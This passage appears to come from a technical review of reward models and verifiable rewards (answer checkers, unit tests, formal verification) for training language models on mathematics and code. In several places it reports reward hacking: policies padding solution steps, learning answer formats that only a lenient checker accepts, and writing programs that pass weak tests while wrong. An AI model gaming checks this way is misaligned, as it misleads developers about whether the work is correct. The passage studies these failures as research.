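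This failure had little to do with how well the reward model ranked finished solutions. Gao, Xu and colleagues stress that such models work well for choosing among answers, and in Li and colleagues' experiments a model that scored steps was usually the best selector. Selection only chooses among answers the policy has already produced, whereas training let the policy change the number of steps, which greatly affected the total reward but not correctness. High pairwise accuracy does not protect against this unless the test pairs include padded solutions.

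These results also understate what a policy might do with a learned reward alone, because the answer key was present throughout. Gao, Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and colleagues in which PPO with only a reward model made a policy worse at reasoning problems.

Another way to limit the damage is to label answers by correctness and use the reward model only to choose which ones to train on. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, sampled five solutions to each problem and checked them against the known answer. They then scored the solutions with a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia and formed a preference pair from the highest-scoring correct solution and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Training on these pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 76.1% to as much as 83.2% on GSM8K and from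 48.2% to 52.4% on MATH. Correctness alone decided which solution in a pair was preferred, so the gains are no evidence that the reward model could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones well enough for training.

### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

One well-known result seems to contradict the idea that a bad reward misdirects training. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with the same rewards. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

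*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and got the same contrast. Random rewards, and rewards for matching a wrong majority answer, noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. They did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually harmed it. The instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model gained only marginally, which suggests that training on these rewards brought out an ability the base model already had.

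Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which are not mutually exclusive. The first is that the benchmark problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. If the Qwen model had already seen the problems, further training might only have to make it recall them more reliably. On a new benchmark that it could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

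The starting score may also have understated the model's ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen base models did much worse when their prompts followed the official chat format. A base model tested in an unfamiliar format can gain many points just by getting used to it, and almost any reward might produce that gain.

A second explanation is that the training algorithm favours what the policy already tends to do. PPO and GRPO use clipping, which limits how far a single update can usefully change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, but a token at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never affects it. Shao and colleagues argued that under random rewards this asymmetry reinforces behaviours that are already common in the model, and that Qwen's tendency to reason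 in a code-like style happens to help with mathematics.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a different account of clipping. It reports that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy (how varied its outputs are) and extracts no information from the rewards. The paper also argues that contamination can't explain its results, because none of its reinforcement-learning datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. However, the model could still have memorised the test problems before the reinforcement learning began.

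The third explanation is that strong models gain more from this kind of training, regardless of family. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which the bias from clipping was too small to act as a useful signal and models other than Qwen also improved. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens that contained no mathematics problem. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning changed the result sharply, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction can prompt the model to produce mathematical reasoning, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

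Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. But the results do refute the claim that training on a bad reward must make a policy less accurate. A reward affects which answers training favours, and J describes the direction of that effect. Training also has other effects on the policy, such as less varied outputs or more consistent formatting, which can raise a score when the policy already has the ability.

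These results do not show that a misleading reward is safe. Random rewards favour neither right nor wrong answers on average, so their J is zero, whereas a reward model with a strong style bias pushes the policy in a consistent direction. The benefit also depends heavily on the model and task. In Rad and colleagues' experiment on Python problems, training with a J of zero barely helped a smaller Qwen model, and a slightly negative J severely damaged its performance.

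Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards produced about three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards produced. A higher MATH-500 score after training with a new reward model is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is good, unless the experiment also includes a random-reward run, a policy from another model family, or problems written after the policy's release.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the outcome

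Testing a reward model on fixed pairs is far cheaper than training a policy with it, so a benchmark that predicted the result of training would be very useful. Developers of three benchmarks have checked how well theirs does:

| Benchmark | Reward models | How they were used | Outcome measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 4 | PPO | Tests of mathematics, code and safety | 0.55 |
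| RewardBench | 4 | PPO | The same | 0.21 |
| PPE | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-16 | Average of seven tests | 0.87 |

For the comparison in the first two rows, Liu and colleagues used four reward models from the Tulu-v2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset, and the four policies trained against them with PPO. They compared the reward models' scores with the policies' results on GSM8K and Big Bench Hard for mathematics, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ for code, and two safety tests. They call the correlation strong in their abstract but moderate in the main text, and its p-value of 0.07 is above the usual threshold for significance. The p-value for RewardBench was 0.51.

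Those p-values are what 12 data points would give, one for each of four models in three subjects. If the points were independent, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from about −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. The real uncertainty is greater, because all the points come from the same four models. The data are too few to show that RM-Bench predicts training results better than RewardBench does.

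The result is also harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code. In mathematics, Hard accuracy varied among the four reward models largely because their style biases differed. The one trained on Chatbot Arena votes (14%) favoured elaborate answers, while the one trained on the Nectar dataset (64%) favoured plain ones. Any link between these scores and the policies' mathematics results might reflect the effect of style bias on training more than the reward models' ability to recognise correct answers. Big Bench Hard also covers many kinds of reasoning besides mathematics.

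Frick and colleagues tested more reward models, but measured human preference instead of correctness. Nine reward models each ranked 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, 500 of which came from MATH. DPO training on the resulting pairs produced one policy per reward model, and visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons. The best policy scored 1216 on the site's scale, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the original. The reward models used to train those four included Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward.

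Among PPE's five subjects with checkable answers, accuracy on MATH pairs best predicted how popular the trained policies were, although accuracy at predicting human votes was a better predictor than any of the five. Code accuracy could predict poorly for an individual model: InternLM2-7B-Reward was right on only 44% of the code pairs, yet it produced the third most popular policy. With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.95, and it is probably somewhat inflated, since Frick and colleagues looked for the best predictors among many measures. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes for these policies.

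*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study and the most informative about the difference between selection and training. It introduced a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick one right answer out of four. It also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned model, on tests that included GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+. A reward model's average score on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the average accuracy of the answers it chose, and with so many models this is unlikely to be due to chance. Scores on the benchmark's mathematics section predicted results in both mathematics and code especially well.

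The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues used it to train the same starting policy with each of 17 of the reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests before training, and 60.3 after DPO on similar preference data. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the same level as DPO. This fits the theoretical result that a reward model's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much a policy learns.

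The policy improved much less when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy, or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. In these cases, several of the most accurate reward models hardly helped. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. A reward model built on the same base model as the policy may be better at judging the kind of text the policy writes.

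For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training runs. A careful developer would also choose the best checkpoint, but reporting only that one hides any later decline, so these results can't show how quickly a policy gets worse if training against a reward model continues. The nine-test average also mixes mathematics and code with other skills. Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's base model, instead of adopting the finished reward model.

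## What developers use to train on maths and code

When training on mathematics and code, developers of recent open models mostly check whether an answer or program is correct and reward it if it passes, rather than scoring it with a preference reward model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They keep learned judgements of quality for open-ended requests such as chat.

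For Llama 3 (2024), Meta used a reward model trained on human preferences to pick the best of several sampled responses as training examples, and then applied DPO. It also used unit tests to help filter the generated code examples. Later that year, Ai2 kept DPO for general preferences in Tulu 3 but added a final stage of PPO, which rewarded mathematics answers that matched an answer key and responses that followed instructions a program could check.

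DeepSeek-R1 (2025) relied mainly on checks to train reasoning. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), its developers used test cases from the programming site LeetCode for code and a set of problems with checkable answers for mathematics. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) says they did this to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy learns to earn reward without doing the task. DeepSeek also wanted to avoid the expense and complication of retraining a learned reward model. But checks alone did not produce a good assistant, and the later stages of training used preferences to improve the model's language.

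### How a check becomes a reward

Suppose that the answer key to a mathematics problem has 3/4 and the policy's response ends with 6/8 in a LaTeX box. A typical check has three steps:

1. **Extract.** A script takes the contents of the last box. If the policy forgot the box, the script may find no answer and give no reward, even if the right number appears in the text.
2. **Normalise.** The script removes spaces, currency signs and text such as "x =", and puts fractions into a standard notation.
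3. **Compare.** Algebra software subtracts one answer from the other and simplifies the result. Here it gets zero, so the answers match and the reward is 1.

Comparing the text alone would have rejected 6/8. The algebraic comparison also accepts x² + 2x + 1 when the key has (x + 1)². Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar check, which applies basic normalisation and then compares the answers in SymPy, an algebra library. Another option is to show a language model the question, the key and the policy's answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) does this for several question-answering datasets, but hides the policy's reasoning from the judge so that the reasoning can't bias the verdict.

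For code, the system extracts the program, compiles it if necessary, and runs it on inputs that the policy hasn't seen, since the policy could otherwise write a program that just prints the expected outputs. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training on 2,847 problems from past olympiad-level programming contests. A C++ program earned 1 if it got full credit on a problem's tests and 0 otherwise. This rule gives no reward for passing only the easy tests, but it also gives a nearly correct program the same 0 as one that fails every test.

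Running untrusted programs on a large scale takes a lot of infrastructure. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a cluster that manages hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once.

### Combining checks with preference rewards

Reports from 2026 describe a similar division of labour. The table adds Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) and StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) to the reports from DeepSeek and Nvidia:

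| Report | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules | Test cases | Generative reward model with written criteria |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Rules | Rules, with a generative reward model on top for coding agents | Generative reward model |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (Super model) | Answer key, applied by a language model | Test cases | Generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed one |
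| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Task-specific verifier | Task-specific verifier | Generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed one and penalises length |

All four use generative reward models for open-ended requests. DeepSeek explicitly gave up scalar reward models and trains the policy itself to act as the judge. The judge may then share the policy's blind spots, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to when it judged its own mistakes on JudgeBench. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites research in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduced the risk of reward hacking. The accuracy of Nvidia's own reward model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rose steadily during training.

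The simplest way to combine the two kinds of reward in one run is to choose the scorer by prompt type. In Nvidia's joint stage, the policy generates 16 responses to each prompt. Tests score the responses to programming prompts, and the reward model scores the responses to chat prompts. GRPO then compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so it never compares a chat score directly with a test result.

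The scales of the rewards can still matter. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which gives every prompt's rewards a similar spread, but *Olmo 3* and *Kimi K2.5* describe algorithms that subtract the group's average and don't divide. With such an algorithm, a chat reward that ranged from 0 to 10 would have far more influence than a test result of 0 or 1, unless the developer rescaled it.

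Developers can also train separate specialists and then merge them. Nvidia trained one teacher model mainly on science, mathematics and code with checked answers, and another on chat, with a generative reward model scoring the responses. The final model then wrote responses to prompts from each area, and the matching teacher supplied a probability for every token. Training made a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the final model did, and less likely if the teacher's probability was lower. This stage needs neither a verifier nor a reward model. DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of its previous model with the same method, using more than ten teachers.

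These reports describe what developers did but rarely include the comparisons that led to their choices. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a partial exception, reports that training on 21 kinds of task at once gave stable gains, while training on only one kind made the model much worse at others. This is a good reason to mix tasks, but it doesn't show whether a preference reward model would have done worse than a check on the same mathematics and code prompts. Closed developers disclose much less about their rewards, so this division between checks and reward models may be less common among them.

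### When answer checks are wrong

Matching an answer to a key is harder than it looks. Yan and colleagues collected 1,000 questions from 41 sources in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one right and one wrong response. At least two people labelled every response. The verifiers saw the answer key and had to accept or reject each response. These are their accuracies in per cent, including results on a harder set of 1,000 responses that had divided five strong language models:

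| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Average | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 83.6 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 45.9 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2 | 70.6 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 87.6 | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 71.8 |

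The rule-based checker averaged 45.9%, below the 50% it would have scored by rejecting every response, since half were wrong. Its scores of 19.4% and 8.6% probably mean that it often failed to read the answer at all and that these failures counted as errors, so the low average doesn't show that it preferred wrong answers. It is designed for mathematical expressions and did much better on those.

In the hard set, 709 of the 1,000 responses were wrong, so the baseline is the 70.9% a verifier would score by rejecting everything. GPT-4o scored only slightly higher, at 72.6%. A policy would learn nothing from a verifier that rejected everything, so accuracy on this set is a poor guide to a verifier's value in training.

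Many of the language models' mistakes were on answers equivalent to the key but written in a different form. A verifier might reject a correct list of values because its order differed from the key's, or a correct expression because the policy hadn't simplified it. GPT-4o correctly judged 87% of answers with several values and 78% of equations.

Better verifiers led to better training in a small experiment. Yan and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem in the GSM8K and MATH training sets, kept those that a verifier accepted, and fine-tuned models on them. The fine-tuned models were consistently more accurate when the verifier was Qwen3-4B than when it was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

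*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared rules and language models as training rewards. It found that a strong model-based verifier was very important for answers that were hard to match, but made less difference on competition problems, many of which have a single number as the answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest verifier it highlights, agreed with the correct labels on 95% of 168 test cases.

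A checker can also be too lenient. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B twelve times with a checker's default setting and twelve times with a stricter one. The two groups ended with nearly the same average accuracy under the default checker. But under the strict checker, two of the default runs ended 55 and 63 points below the matching strict runs, apparently because those policies had learned to write answers that only the lenient checker accepted. None of the strict runs drifted in this way. A developer who evaluated a policy with the same checker used to train it would miss this problem.

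### What tests don't catch

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. For example, the faulty binary search described earlier would earn full reward on the list [3, 5, 7, 9] if the tests searched only for 5, 7 and 8, which is not in the list. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with two easy tests per problem, a policy learned to write such programs.

More tests help, and developers often generate them with language models, but *Themis* warns that many such methods are circular. If a method keeps the tests that most sampled programs agree on, a mistake shared by those programs can become the expected output. Tests also usually supply well-formed inputs, so they can miss a program that mishandles input it should reject.

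Much real code is hard to test because programs outside contests usually depend on other files and libraries. A fragment in a language such as Rust or Go may not compile without the surrounding module. Rewarding only code that runs by itself therefore trains the policy on an unrepresentative sample of programming.

Tests of correct output also don't measure other qualities that developers want. *Themis* evaluates reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages, covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Some pairs come from changes that developers merged into GitHub projects. A merged change is reasonable evidence that someone preferred the new version, but it doesn't prove that version is better in every respect. Most existing scalar reward models do little better than guess on readability and security, so they can't make up for what the tests miss.

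A system can measure a program's speed by timing it, but timings vary with whatever else the machine is doing. They therefore make a noisy reward unless the program runs in a tightly controlled environment.

### Proofs and formal checking

Mathematical proofs have no final answer to compare with a key, and every step matters. Yan and colleagues therefore excluded them from their benchmark and suggested formal languages as a better way to check them. In Lean, for example, the author writes the proof as code, and a program accepts it only if each step follows from the rules. When DeepSeek evaluates its models on formal mathematics, it counts a submission as correct only if a strict checker accepts it. In one version of this evaluation, the model first writes informal solutions and checks them itself, then uses those that pass to guide the formal proof.

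Formal checking also works for programs. In the language Dafny, a programmer states what the program must achieve, and the checker tries to prove that it does so for every allowed input. This avoids missing cases that a small test suite leaves out, but only if the statement is complete. If the statement only requires a sorting function to return a sorted list, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

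*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used feedback from the Dafny checker as a reward. The average training reward rose quickly and had reached 0.752 by the end of the first run, but the reward on problems outside the training set had fallen to 0.539. This looks like overfitting, and the study also examined whether the model had found ways to collect partial rewards without verifying programs. Even if a sound checker can guarantee that an accepted proof is valid, the policy may not have learned a skill that carries over to new problems.

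### Whether to use preference rewards on checkable tasks

The best reason not to use preference reward models on checkable tasks is that they lack the information in an answer key. In Yan and colleagues' tests, half the responses were right, so a verifier's accuracy can be compared with a reward model's pairwise accuracy if ties count as half a success. Used as a verifier, Qwen3-32B scored 95.8% with the key and 78.9% without it. Without a key, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked 63.5% of the pairs correctly, and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a much larger reward model specialised in mathematics, ranked 78.0%.

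Training with a verifier is limited to problems whose answers can be checked, and it gives the policy no guidance on how to present an answer. It may also be less necessary than it seems. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on mathematics with a verifier to training on chat prompts with a reward model. Policies trained with the reward model did nearly as well on mathematics and code, and also improved on open-ended responses, where gains from the verifier soon levelled off. The results held for several reward models and for policies from more than one model family.

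The study is the strongest evidence here against a strict separation, but it doesn't vindicate the reward models that failed on RM-Bench. Its reward models included Skywork-Reward-V2, whose training labels were extensively checked. It also trained small policies to answer in a single turn without extended reasoning, and examined what reinforcement learning brings out in a base model. The experiments with random rewards showed that a policy's mathematics score can rise because training draws out an ability it already has. An accurate reward may matter more for teaching a policy to solve problems it can't yet solve.

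Others propose fixing reward models by training them on labels checked for correctness. The main advantage is that a learned model can score a fragment of code that won't run, in a language for which nobody has written tests. *Themis* trained reward models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on over 350,000 pairs of programs, and found that learning to judge readability and similar qualities need not interfere with judging correctness. *Aletheia* found that verifiers trained on test results could supervise much larger policies.

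Repairing a reward model requires labelled data, and the labelling often needs the same answer keys and tests that the model is supposed to replace. Where a reliable check already exists, even a well-repaired model can only approximate it, and the policy may learn to exploit the model's remaining errors. Repair is therefore much easier to justify for code that is hard to test than for contest problems.

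A compromise is to check answers first and use a reward model only to rank those that pass. If the check is right, style bias can't make a wrong answer score above a right one. Moonshot does something similar for coding agents, applying generative reward models "on top of verified reward signals" to judge qualities such as helpfulness and the right level of detail. It is unclear from this phrase whether a program must pass its tests before the reward model's score counts.

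Adding a style score to the correctness reward can cause a problem with GRPO. Suppose a right answer gets 1, and every answer, right or wrong, gets up to 0.2 more for style. Right answers always score higher than wrong ones, but if every answer to a hard problem is wrong, only style separates them. If half the answers get 0.18 and the rest 0.02, dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for right and wrong answers in a group that is half right. The policy would then learn style from the problems it can't solve. Multiplying the style score by the result of the correctness check avoids this, because all the wrong answers then get zero.

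Nvidia used this kind of gate when it trained a teacher model on questions about videos. Long reasoning could reduce the reward for a correct answer by up to 5%, but it did not change the reward for a wrong one.

Style bias remains among the answers that pass the gate. When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's division scales up even small differences in reward that come from style, so the policy may still drift towards longer or more heavily formatted answers. The gate also depends entirely on the check, and a faulty program that passes a weak test suite can earn extra reward for looking good. When no answer passes, the reward model can't help.
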